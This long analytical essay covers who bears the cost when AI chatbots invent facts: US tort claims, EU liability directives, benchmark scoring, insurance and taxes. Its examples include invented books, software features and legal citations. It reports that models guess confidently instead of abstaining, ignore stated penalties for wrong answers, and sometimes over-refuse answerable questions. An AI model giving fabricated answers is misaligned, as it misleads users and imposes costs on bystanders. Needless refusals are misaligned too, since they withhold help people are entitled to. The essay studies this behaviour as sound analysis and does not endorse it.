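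The rule can be harsh. In 1997 part of a wall fell from a New York office tower, and the city closed the surrounding streets. A delicatessen half a block away had to shut for five weeks, but the collapse had not damaged its property. New York's highest court held in *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods v. Finlandia Center* (2001) that the tower's owner had no duty to protect the delicatessen from lost income. California's Supreme Court ruled similarly in 2019 against businesses that lost customers because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles.

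Judges fear that liability for such losses would have no limit. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender sued accountants who had certified the books of an insolvent company. Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The same concern applies to an invented book title, since people can ask for it at any library in the world and keep asking for years.

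Some courts make exceptions. After a chemical leak at a New Jersey rail yard, the authorities evacuated an airline's terminal for 12 hours. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), the state's Supreme Court let the airline sue for its lost business. The court limited such claims to particular victims, or members of an identifiable class, who the defendant had reason to know would probably lose money. The judges wanted defendants to be able to predict fairly precisely who those victims were and what they stood to lose.

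Soundslice might meet this test if it had complained to OpenAI and the false answers had continued, because OpenAI would then have known which company was losing time and why. Before any complaint, Soundslice was one of millions of businesses that ChatGPT might describe wrongly. The library could argue that libraries are an obvious place to ask for an invented book, but the developer cannot tell which library a patron will visit.

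Even if a court recognised a duty, Soundslice and the library would have trouble proving their losses. A court might subtract the value of Soundslice's new users from its damages. The library would have to show which model invented the title. It pays its librarians the same salary whether they search for nonexistent novels or help other patrons, so a developer could argue that the library lost no money. That argument leaves out the patrons who got less help, but they would have even more trouble proving a loss.

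### Misrepresentation without a believer

Negligent misrepresentation is an exception to the rule against recovering pure economic loss, and Jake Moffatt won his case against Air Canada on this ground. In the usual American version, someone who carelessly supplies false information in the course of business must compensate people who lose money by justifiably relying on it in their own business dealings. The supplier must also have meant to guide the claimant or known that the claimant would receive the information.

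Soundslice fails because it never relied on ChatGPT's answer. Adrian Holovaty knew that the feature didn't exist, and built it because users wanted it.

A library comes slightly closer to showing reliance. A librarian spends an hour searching partly because the title sounds real, and in that sense she acts on the false answer. But she searches because she doesn't know whether the book exists, so a court would probably say she was investigating the claim rather than relying on it. The library would have a stronger case if it had paid a dealer to find the book, but it would still have to show that the developer knew the answer would reach a library.

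Soundslice might do better with a claim for injurious falsehood, which is similar to defamation but protects a business's money instead of its reputation, so the false statement need not be insulting. Soundslice would have to prove a definite financial loss that OpenAI should have expected, and that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. It would be almost impossible to prove knowledge or recklessness before anyone had complained to OpenAI. The claim would be more plausible if Soundslice had sent OpenAI a clear letter and the same answer had kept appearing for weeks, though the gain from new users would still make it hard to prove a loss.

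### Is a false answer a defective product?

Eran Kahana, a technology lawyer, thinks Nippon Life should treat ChatGPT as a badly designed product. In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, he applies a common test, under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For legal questions, his alternatives include a built-in refusal to draw conclusions about a user's own case, a warning about which court rules the system doesn't cover, and outside vetting before release. He argues that a manufacturer cannot use a disclaimer to escape liability for a dangerous design.

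Kahana prefers this approach to making developers liable for each statement a chatbot makes, a liability he considers limitless and practically uninsurable. A real advantage is that a court would only have to decide whether the developer built reasonable controls against a foreseeable kind of harm, and its answer would apply to every user. But the refusals he proposes would not help Soundslice or a library, because neither case involves legal advice. For them, the alternative design would be a chatbot that checks a company's help pages before describing a feature, or a library catalogue before recommending a book.

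American product liability law may not apply to false information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The two plaintiffs had needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A chatbot is software as well as a source of statements, and some judges have treated the two separately. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product claims against Character.AI over her son's death to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

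Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* presents two March 2026 verdicts against Meta as a guide to Nippon Life's case. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about safety and endangered children, resulting in $375 million in civil penalties. A California jury awarded $6 million after finding Meta and YouTube negligent in designing platforms that caused addiction and mental health harm. Both cases succeeded despite the argument that the companies were merely hosting other people's content.

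But neither involved a claim like the library's. New Mexico was enforcing a consumer protection law, and the California claimant had suffered personal harm. American product liability law also normally excludes pure economic loss, so a claimant can prove that the design was defective and still lose. A lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University involves physical harm. OpenAI instead argues there that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

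### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public, such as the use of a road or clean water. A private claimant must also show an injury different in kind from the public's. The Madison Avenue delicatessen also brought this claim and lost, because the street closure had hurt every business nearby in the same way.

A public nuisance claim would be hard to make because courts have not recognised a general public right to accurate information, even though invented references, like pollution, spread through resources that everyone uses, such as catalogues and journals. Soundslice could argue that its injury is unusual, since few other companies have had to build a feature because of a chatbot, but it would struggle to identify a public right that ChatGPT had interfered with.

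A public library is a better claimant in one respect, since governments often bring nuisance cases on the public's behalf. In 2024 a federal judge in California let school districts pursue nuisance claims against social media companies over the cost of responding to students' mental health problems. Those districts, like a library, had spent public money dealing with the effects of a product that other people used. But in *City of Chicago v. Beretta* (2004), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim against gun makers and held that the city could not recover the ordinary cost of public services through tort law. That rule could also bar a library's claim, since answering patrons' questions is an ordinary public service.

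| US claim | Soundslice | Public library |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Usually fails as pure economic loss; might succeed in a state like New Jersey if the answers continued after a complaint | Usually fails as pure economic loss; hard to predict which library will be affected |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Fails, since Soundslice knew the claim was false | Probably fails, since a search is not reliance |
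| Injurious falsehood | Might succeed after a clear complaint, if it can prove a net loss | Fails unless the answer was about the library |
| Product liability | A design defect is arguable, but the loss is of the wrong kind | Same, and the library must also identify the model |
| Public nuisance | Fails without a public right | Unlikely, though a public body is better placed to bring it |

Even if the law changed, the small size of each loss would discourage most of these claims. Nippon Life's suit is in federal court because the parties are from different states and the company claims more than $75,000. At $50 an hour, a library would have to lose more than 1,500 hours to exceed that threshold. It could use a small claims court, but preparing the case would probably take longer than the search did. Libraries could try to sue as a group, though each might have to prove which titles it looked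 for and which model invented them.

### The European directives

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, states that software is a product, which is still in doubt in American law. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still governs older products, but a substantial update can bring an existing AI system under the new rules.

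A claimant must prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely and the technology makes proving it excessively difficult. The claimant need not have bought or used the product. There is no minimum loss, whereas the 1985 directive excluded property damage below €500.

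The directive compensates only natural persons, not companies or public bodies, so Soundslice and a public library cannot claim under it. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. It also covers financial losses that result from one of these harms. Under its preamble, pure economic loss should not trigger liability by itself, so a self-employed researcher who wasted a week on invented sources would get no compensation either.

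A confabulation that destroys personal data could qualify. If a coding assistant invents a command for freeing disk space, and someone runs it on a relative's laptop and wipes the family photographs, the relative has lost data without ever using the assistant. The company might still argue that the software worked and only the information was wrong, because the preamble also states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court applied the 1985 directive to an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is more like the newspaper's advice or more like a malfunction.

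The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused what its system produced. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

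The withdrawal left fault and proof to national law, but the proposal would not have required countries to compensate new kinds of loss. It would have helped a library prove causation only where its lost time already counted as damage, and national laws differ widely on whether it does. France's general rule on fault does not exclude pure economic loss, so a French library could at least argue that the developer was careless and caused it a definite loss. German negligence law mainly protects listed interests such as health and property. It also protects a business from direct interference with its operations, but that protection would be hard to apply to a company that merely received customers by mistake.

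### Should developers owe bystanders a duty of care?

One argument for a wider duty is that developers now face less discipline than the professionals whose work their products imitate. In *Bloomberg Government*, the lawyers Matthew Richardson and Jase Panebianco write that human lawyers risk malpractice claims, disbarment and sanctions, whereas AI providers "free ride" on the profession's discipline. This is partly fair, but American lawyers generally owe no duty of care to their clients' opponents. If Dela Torre's own lawyer had carelessly filed 87 weak papers, Nippon Life could have asked for sanctions but probably could not have sued him for negligence. If OpenAI owed Nippon Life a duty of care, its liability to the company would be wider than a lawyer's.

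In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) argue for a new duty on developers to address "careless speech", meaning plausible answers with errors and misleading references that gradually damage science, education and shared knowledge. They find that existing European duties to tell the truth are too narrow to deal with it. Their argument fits libraries and journals well, because the harm builds up from many small errors that nobody would sue over separately. For the same reason, it supports regulation at least as much as private lawsuits.

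The economic case against compensating pure economic loss is weaker for libraries than for shops. William Bishop argued in *Economic Loss in Tort* (1982) that one business's loss is often another's gain. If an invented special drives an angry customer from one pizzeria to another, the sale moves to the second pizzeria, so society loses much less than the first pizzeria does. But nobody gains the hour that a librarian spends looking for a book that doesn't exist. Another common reason for denying compensation, that businesses can protect themselves by contract, doesn't apply to a library either, since it has no contract with the developer.

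Cardozo's worry about unlimited liability is harder to answer. A duty of reasonable care would not make developers pay for every error, because each claimant would have to name a precaution the developer should have taken. But courts would have to hear many disputes over small sums, and developers might respond by making their models refuse to answer useful questions.

Those refusals may do the most harm to people who cannot afford an alternative. The Georgetown law professor Jonah Perlin says in *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) that AI, on balance, gives people access to the legal system that they would not otherwise have. He thinks the main task is to make existing safeguards, such as checking citations, work on a larger scale. Kahana accepts that Dela Torre turned to the only legal help she could readily get, but still blames OpenAI for offering it without adequate controls. Checking whether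 cited cases exist would meet part of his objection without taking the help away. It would have caught *Carr v. Gateway*, though not the other 86 filings.

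## What developers gain and lose from invented answers today

Libraries and small businesses are unlikely to win damages from a developer, so a developer's main reason to prevent confabulations is that its customers dislike them. This gives bystanders some protection, because many of the errors that hurt them hurt customers as well. A programmer whose coding assistant invents a package name usually sees the installation fail and can switch to a rival's assistant. Lawyers fined for citing nonexistent cases will look for a tool that invents fewer, which also helps their opponents.

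Bystanders get much less protection when users never discover the error or blame somebody else for it. When Stefanina's would not sell a second pizza for $4, customers shouted at its staff. A reader who can't borrow *Tidewater Dreams* may think the library has a poor collection. An author whose paper contains an invented reference may have finished the paper sooner and heard no complaints. A developer that listens to its users will probably fix invented package names first.

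### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Developers compare models on benchmarks, sets of test questions with known answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring encourages models to bluff. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave credit only for right answers, so "I don't know" scored no better than a mistake.

Suppose a model has to name the authors of 100 novels. It knows 50 of them, and for each of the others it has a guess with a one in five chance of being right. If it always guesses, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong. If it admits ignorance, it gets 50 right and none wrong. Which approach scores better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer:

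| Points lost per wrong answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it admits ignorance | Worth guessing only if more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 | 0% sure |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 50% sure |
| 3 | −60 | 50 | 75% sure |
| 9 | −300 | 50 | 90% sure |

The last column comes from a short calculation. If p is the chance that a guess is right and L is the penalty, a guess earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. This is above zero only when:

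> p > L ÷ (1 + L)

For guesses that are right one time in five, any penalty above a quarter of a point makes it better not to answer.

Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model scored two points higher on accuracy but gave almost three times as many false answers.

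Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested a simple remedy on four leading models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. The reported scores imply that this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% and its right answers from 49% to 42%. Per 100 questions, users would lose seven right answers and third parties would be exposed to 30 fewer wrong ones. That looks like a good trade, but a developer that wants to lead an accuracy ranking has to refuse it, because the ranking counts only right answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and hold back when there is one. Under those rules, the remedy raised the scores of all four models.

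The argument explains why a developer might hesitate to make its model more cautious, but no benchmark forces it to release a model that guesses when it is uncertain. Three of the original paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and blaming benchmarks draws attention away from the company's own choices. Developers decide what to reward in training, and with gpt-5-thinking-mini, OpenAI accepted slightly lower accuracy in return for far fewer errors.

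### Do newer models hold back?

The four models in the 2026 experiment abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But at penalties of three and nine points, each would have scored better by always abstaining.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found even less response to penalties. They told models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but the models still answered almost every question. Their stated confidence did give some indication of which answers were likely to be wrong. When Wang and colleagues used it to decide which answers to withhold, GPT-5-mini's average loss at high penalties on a very hard test fell by more than four-fifths.

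The wording of an instruction may affect a model's caution more than the stakes do. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told small open models to answer only if they were more than 75% sure. Adding that the reply must be either an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. After that, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made almost no difference. The models could answer 35–61% of the questions correctly when required to answer, so they were now withholding many correct answers. Larger models may follow such instructions better, but developers probably can't get well-judged caution through instructions alone. They would have to train the model differently or add a separate check that withholds doubtful answers.

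Some developers seem to have made progress. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a newer version of the index that Claude Fable 5 once led, deducts a point for each wrong answer. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. A year later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 out of 100, even though Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy.

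Models with high scores can still differ widely in how often they give wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 and got 68% of the questions right, which means it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and published hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, so Fable 5.1 gave more than four times as many wrong answers. A new model also does not always guess less than the one it replaces. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by seven points on this benchmark while answering more often when it was uncertain.

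A one-point penalty suits users who mind a wrong answer about as much as they value a right one. Suppose each wrong answer also harms a library, on average, eight times as much as it harms the user. A penalty that counts both harms is then nine points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. Whenever it is between 50% and 90% sure, its users want it to guess even though the librarians would rather it didn't. A developer that cares only about its users has no reason to prevent the confabulations that result from those guesses.

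### What caution costs

Developers may also displease users when their models decline to answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with a mix of true answers, false answers and, for most participants, some refusals. People rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones but still found them more satisfying than refusals. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was about 0.75 points higher for true answers than for false ones, and on average nearly two points higher for answers of either kind than for refusals.

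Explaining refusals helped when they were rare. When the system refused two of 18 questions, an explanation such as "I found conflicting information" raised satisfaction with the refusal from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. People also did not think that a system that sometimes refused was any more accurate when it did answer, which may be the most discouraging result for a careful developer.

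The experiment probably makes false answers look better than they would in real life, because participants didn't have to act on them by, for example, travelling to a nonexistent hot spring or explaining an invented case to a judge. People who use AI for serious work may also value honesty more. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes a chatbot for policy and development research that admits when it has no answer. One user told the researchers that "I don't know" was "half of the answer" they were looking for, but another said they would use Google if the chatbot kept saying it didn't know.

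These reactions affect training as well as sales, because developers often use people's ratings to decide which answers a model should learn to give. If raters prefer a plausible falsehood to a refusal, better benchmarks will remove only part of the reward for guessing.

Too much caution also makes a model less useful. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but refused more than half of those it should have been able to answer. Even for libraries, the highest refusal rate is not the best one, because a patron who gets no answer may take an answerable question to the librarian.

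A model could often check a claim instead of refusing to answer, but checking takes computing time and may make the user wait. The remedy that Kalai and colleagues tested requires generating two answers and comparing them, while an ordinary chatbot generates only one. A web search adds another delay, and a fee if the developer buys the search from another company.

Suppose, for illustration, that looking up a book before recommending it costs the developer one cent, and that one in 500 unchecked recommendations leads a library to spend $17 on a search. The lookup then saves libraries about 3.4 cents per recommendation, more than three times its cost. But the developer receives none of those savings, so it will pay for the lookup only if the extra accuracy brings in at least a cent from users.

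### What the terms of service can do

Developers also use their terms of service to make users responsible for what they do with an answer. OpenAI's *Usage policies*, revised in October 2025, forbid using its products to provide "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

The change did not stop ChatGPT from answering legal questions. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* notes that people can still ask for legal, medical and financial advice as before, and describes the revision as essentially an attempt to limit liability. Graciela Dela Torre began using ChatGPT against Nippon Life months before the change. Someone in her position today could probably get much the same help, but OpenAI could now argue that the user had broken its rules. The clause doesn't mention invented books, restaurant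 specials or software features.

Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes Google and Anthropic as protecting themselves in similar ways. It quotes Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen, who thinks people have some responsibility to understand that a machine is not their lawyer. That is reasonable advice for users, but a librarian who understands a chatbot's limits still has to look for the book it invented when a patron requests it.

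A contract generally binds only those who agree to it, so Dela Torre could not give up Nippon Life's right to sue by accepting OpenAI's terms. The terms may still help OpenAI as evidence that it warned the user, though courts in Georgia and Munich gave such warnings very different weight.

### Insurers step back

A business's general liability insurance may not pay if its chatbot harms somebody. Such policies typically cover injury, property damage and some other wrongs, including defamation. In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The insurance agents' trade association Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes the broadest, form CG 40 47, which removes all of that cover when the harm arises from generative AI.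 A narrower form, CG 35 08, removes cover for injury and property damage caused by a company's products or completed work.

A small company whose chatbot invented a lawsuit against a competitor could therefore have to pay for its own defence. The exclusions change very little for an hour of wasted library time, which an ordinary policy would probably not have covered anyway because it isn't injury, property damage or defamation. Insurance for technology errors is a closer match. According to the law firm Fenwick, such policies could cover liability for faulty software without mentioning AI, but insurers are now stating explicitly whether AI is covered, and they exclude it more often than they include it.

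Nobody yet knows how many policies will carry the exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that insurers were filing more of them, but that their use might not become clear until policies came up for renewal. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Carrier Management (2026) that interest was high, but that new exclusions tend to attract a lot of interest.

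It is unclear whether insurance exclusions make companies more careful. An insurer that covers a chatbot can ask how the company tests it and charge more if the testing is poor. Without cover, the company has to pay every successful claim itself, which should make it more careful unless it is too small to pay. Neither effect helps a bystander who has no legal claim.

### Reporting an invention

ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot all let users rate an answer. Adrian Holovaty could have reported the false claim about Soundslice by asking ChatGPT about guitar tablature until it gave the wrong answer, then marking that answer as bad. But ChatGPT might have answered him correctly while still giving other people the wrong answer. OpenAI also can't learn from a bad rating that another company is receiving useless uploads every day.

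OpenAI's *Usage policies* link to a form for reporting content. But the policies cover what users may do, and someone who asks how to play a piece of guitar music has broken no rule. A report about Soundslice might therefore not fit the process, even if a person at OpenAI read it.

Google's response to complaints is better documented because some complaints ended in court. False claims about the Munich publishers and Wolf River kept appearing after they complained, although both had lawyers and were accusing Google of defamation. A restaurant that politely asks Google to correct its pizza prices would probably get less attention.

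People in the EU can also ask a company to correct inaccurate personal data under data protection law. Guillaume Cabanac could use that right if a chatbot kept crediting him with a paper he never wrote. The right doesn't cover false claims about a company's software features or a library's catalogue.

A business can also publish the correct information itself, as Stefanina's did on Facebook. A chatbot that searches the web may find such a page and stop repeating the mistake, but one that answers without searching will not.

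## Which rule would put the cost on the party best able to prevent it

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi wanted the law to make the cheapest cost avoider bear the loss, because that party will then take any precaution that costs less than the loss. When a librarian wastes half an hour, the cheapest cost avoider could be the developer, the user, or the librarian, who could have stopped searching sooner. Shavell (2005) notes in *Liability for Accidents* that the idea assumes either party could prevent the accident alone, with one fixed precaution. If each can prevent only some of the harm, it may be best for both to act.

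Judge Learned Hand proposed a related test in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A person is negligent for leaving out a precaution when:

> B < P × L

Under the Hand formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers the formula for AI developers, but notes that scholars disagree about defining negligence this way. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, preferred that courts ask only which party was best placed to compare the cost of the precaution with the cost of the harm and act on the result. That party would be strictly liable for the harm, whether or not it was careless.

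The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity people do. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) gives the example of taxis that sometimes hit pedestrians even when their drivers are careful. Under negligence, careful drivers owe nothing for these accidents, so fares don't include their cost and people take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover the accidents and people take fewer rides. A chatbot's developer corresponds to the taxi driver, its users to the passengers, and librarians to the pedestrians.

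### An invented book

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers that each recommend one book, and 200 of the books do not exist. Users ask librarians for one in ten of the titles, so librarians get 1,000 requests, 20 of them for nonexistent books. A librarian searches for 30 minutes before giving up on each of those 20. A user could check a title in one minute. The developer could look up every title automatically for 0.2 cents an answer and catch nine in ten of the nonexistent books. In this example, whose numbers are all invented, everyone's time is worth $30 an hour.

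| Who acts | Cost of acting | Librarians' remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $300 | $300 |
| Users check each title before asking | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| Developer looks up every title | $20 | $30 | $50 |

The developer is clearly the cheapest avoider. Having users check every title costs more than having nobody check, even though a user's check takes one-thirtieth of the time a librarian spends on a fake, because users have to check 1,000 titles to find 20 fakes. Their checks pay for themselves only if more than one title in 30 is invented, and here it is one in 50. If the model invented a fifth of its titles, librarians would lose $3,000, and spending $500 of users' time on checks would be worthwhile unless the developer did the lookup. Real users can also save time by checking only the titles that look doubtful, and they may want to check anyway to avoid a pointless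 trip.

Hand's formula gives the same answer. The lookup prevents 18 searches per 10,000 answers, so P × L is 0.18% of $15, or 2.7 cents. The lookup costs only 0.2 cents, so the developer would be negligent to skip it. For a user about to ask a librarian, P × L is 2% of $15, or 30 cents, but the check takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time, so skipping it would not be negligent.

Users may not check AI answers much in any case. According to ERP Today's *German Court Raises Legal Stakes for Google's AI-Generated Search Answers*, Pew found that people clicked a link inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages with one. Many of those searches were probably too trivial to need checking, so the figure does not show what people do before they go to a library. But a rule that relied on users to check would probably have to change their habits a great deal.

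*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports a growing consensus among scholars, with many caveats, that developers are the cheapest cost avoiders for AI. The paper does not argue for that view itself, and it is about the most advanced models and the catastrophes they might cause. For everyday confabulations, which party is best able to prevent the cost depends on what the chatbot invents.

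### An invented feature

Now suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers a month about small companies' software and keeps repeating five false claims, each about a different company's product. Each claim leads 40 users a month to contact that company, which spends ten minutes on each user. The five companies together lose $1,000 a month.

Users can't easily check these claims, because help pages seldom list what a product doesn't do, and asking the company makes work for it, as calls about specials did for the pizzeria. The developer has no complete list of features to search either. It could make the chatbot read the relevant help pages before each answer. But if that cost 2 cents an answer and caught half of the false claims, the developer would spend $2,000 a month to save the companies $500.

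The company can tell at once that the feature doesn't exist. If it takes half an hour to report the mistake and someone at the developer takes an hour to confirm and correct it, each claim costs $45 to fix, or $225 for all five. Correcting them would save $1,000 a month for as long as the chatbot would otherwise have kept repeating them. The cheapest solution therefore requires both parties, since the company is best placed to notice the mistake and only the developer can correct it.

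This could change as AI gets cheaper. If reading the help pages costs less than half a cent per answer, the developer should have the AI check them before it answers.

### Making the developer pay

In the library example, both strict liability and negligence should lead the developer to install the lookup. Under strict liability, the developer would pay $50 with the lookup ($20 for the lookup and $30 to the libraries) and $300 without it. Under negligence, a developer that installed the lookup would pay only the $20, and the libraries would bear the remaining $30.

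That $30 comes to 0.3 cents an answer. A strictly liable developer might raise its prices slightly or limit its free version, and people would ask fewer idle questions. The two rules differ little here because the lookup works so well. In the software example, no precaution is worth taking before a complaint, so the companies would bear the whole $1,000 a month under negligence, while the developer would pay a cent an answer under strict liability. The choice between the two rules therefore matters most for confabulations that are hard to prevent.

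Strict liability is also easier for courts to apply, because they only have to measure the harm. Under negligence they also have to know what each precaution would have cost and achieved, which the developer usually knows better than anyone else. But if the developer had to pay for every minute of a search, the librarian would have less reason to stop. Shavell says the usual solution is to deny payment to victims who did not take reasonable care. A court could also award a flat $15 for each search. Shavell argues that rough averages often work as well as exact damages, because whoever causes the harm rarely knows beforehand how large it will be.

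Existing law mostly denies compensation for lost time, but even if it allowed it, few libraries would sue over $15. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that victims receive, and the ratio would be far worse for such small claims. He shows that legal costs can defeat a useful rule. In his example, an accident that causes $100 of harm is certain to happen unless the injurer takes a $1 precaution, which cuts its probability to 1%. Suing costs $200, so no victim sues, nobody takes the precaution, and society loses $100. If victims did sue, the injurer would take the precaution, and the expected cost would be $4, which is the $1 precaution plus a 1% chance of $300 in harm and legal costs.

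One remedy is to raise damages to make up for claims nobody brings. If only one search in 100 led to a payment, Shavell's rule would set the payment at 100 times the loss, or $1,500. This would restore the developer's incentive, but it would also give libraries a reason to hunt for invented titles. Most of that problem would be avoided if the developer paid the library $15 plus its costs, and paid the rest to the state as a fine.

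#### When several parties are at fault

The title *Tidewater Dreams* passed from a model through a freelancer and a newspaper before it reached a library. If strict liability split the loss among them, each would have too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a thorough check cost a developer $200 and saved libraries $270. A developer that owed half of the libraries' losses would save only $135, so it would not run the check. A negligence rule can work better because a careless party has to pay the whole loss if everyone else was careful.

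A developer might also argue that the user's failure to check broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow this defence only when a user had bypassed the model's safeguards with a sophisticated trick. A patron who simply believes a book recommendation has not bypassed any safeguards.

Often nobody knows which model invented the title. Courts can then divide the loss by market share, so that a developer with 40% of the market pays $6 of the cost of each $15 search. The library then doesn't have to trace the title to a particular model. But as Shavell points out, market share doesn't show whose product is safer. A developer that halved its rate of invented titles would still pay 40% of what the industry owed.

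### Making the user pay

If patrons had to pay $15 for each invented title they brought in, the expected charge would be 30 cents a request. A check costs 50 cents, so most patrons would rightly not bother. But no library would pursue a patron for $15. Fee shifting would make the claim worth bringing, but it would also make patrons too careful. If a patron also had to pay $300 in legal costs, the expected charge would rise to $6.30 a request, and every patron would check every title. For every 1,000 requests, patrons would spend $500 of their time to save librarians $300.

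User liability makes more sense in court. If an invented precedent takes the other side's lawyer two hours to deal with, and the lawyer who cited it could have checked it in a minute, both at $350 an hour, checking is worthwhile when more than one citation in 120 is invented. The judge is already hearing the case, so ordering the lawyer to pay adds little expense.

The rule is weakest against people who can't pay for the harm they cause. Someone who owns $100 and could cause a $700 loss can lose only $100, so they take only as much care as a $100 loss would justify. Shavell explains that the law can also hold liable a party that has more money and some control over the person who caused the harm, as it does when employers pay for their employees' mistakes. For the summer reading list, that party would probably be the newspapers, which could have demanded a check before printing it. Checking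 the 15 titles once would have protected every library where readers later asked for them.

### A duty to correct after notice

Another rule would let developers wait for a complaint but make them act on it. German law already treats ordinary search engines this way, as Oxford Law Blogs notes.

This duty suits the software example, where the company knows the truth and the chatbot keeps repeating the same mistake. A company that loses $200 a month is unlikely to sue a developer that ignores its notices, so the duty would need a fixed penalty, perhaps $500 for each valid notice that the developer fails to act on within two weeks. The two sides would need a court only if they disagreed.

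The main running cost is reviewing the notices. Some companies would use them to remove accurate criticism, and others to damage a rival. If nine notices in ten were wrong or dishonest and each took an hour to review, each valid correction would cost about $315. The correction would still be worthwhile if the chatbot would otherwise have repeated the claim for more than about seven weeks.

For invented books, the rule achieves much less. A title that a chatbot invents in one private conversation may never come up again, so correcting it may prevent nothing. Newspaper lists are an exception, because many people read the same title. In both examples, the bystander bears all the losses before the notice.

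### Taxes and compensation funds

With a tax, no one has to trace an invented title to the model that produced it. In the library example, the chatbot causes an average loss of 3 cents an answer, so the government could charge 3 cents an answer. But a flat tax would give the developer no reason to install the lookup, because the developer would pay the same tax either way. If the tax fell to 0.3 cents for chatbots with the lookup, installing it would cost the developer 0.2 cents an answer and save 2.7 cents in tax.

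Faivre and Cen suggest a similar rule, which would let governments reduce the tax on systems that do well on public benchmarks for qualities such as safety, fairness and privacy. Benchmarks could also measure accuracy about books or businesses. Faivre and Cen warn that firms may learn to pass the tests without reducing the underlying risk. Testing a random sample of a chatbot's real answers would make that harder.

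The paper does not recommend any single AI tax. The options it discusses include taxes on tokens (the small units of text that models process), on purchases of AI services, and on unusually high profits. A tax on high profits could make the largest developers contribute to the cost of misinformation and other harms that are difficult to trace. It would raise money but do little to make answers more accurate, because the tax on a dollar of profit would not depend on the chatbot's accuracy.

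A tax could be fairly cheap to administer because tax authorities already know how to collect and audit payments. Faivre and Cen add that the US Congress can pass tax laws through a special budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, which makes a tax easier to enact than most other AI rules. The rate is hard to choose because the government must estimate losses in advance, whereas a court applying strict liability measures a loss that has already happened. Estimates of the losses from invented references in scientific papers are too uncertain to set a rate.

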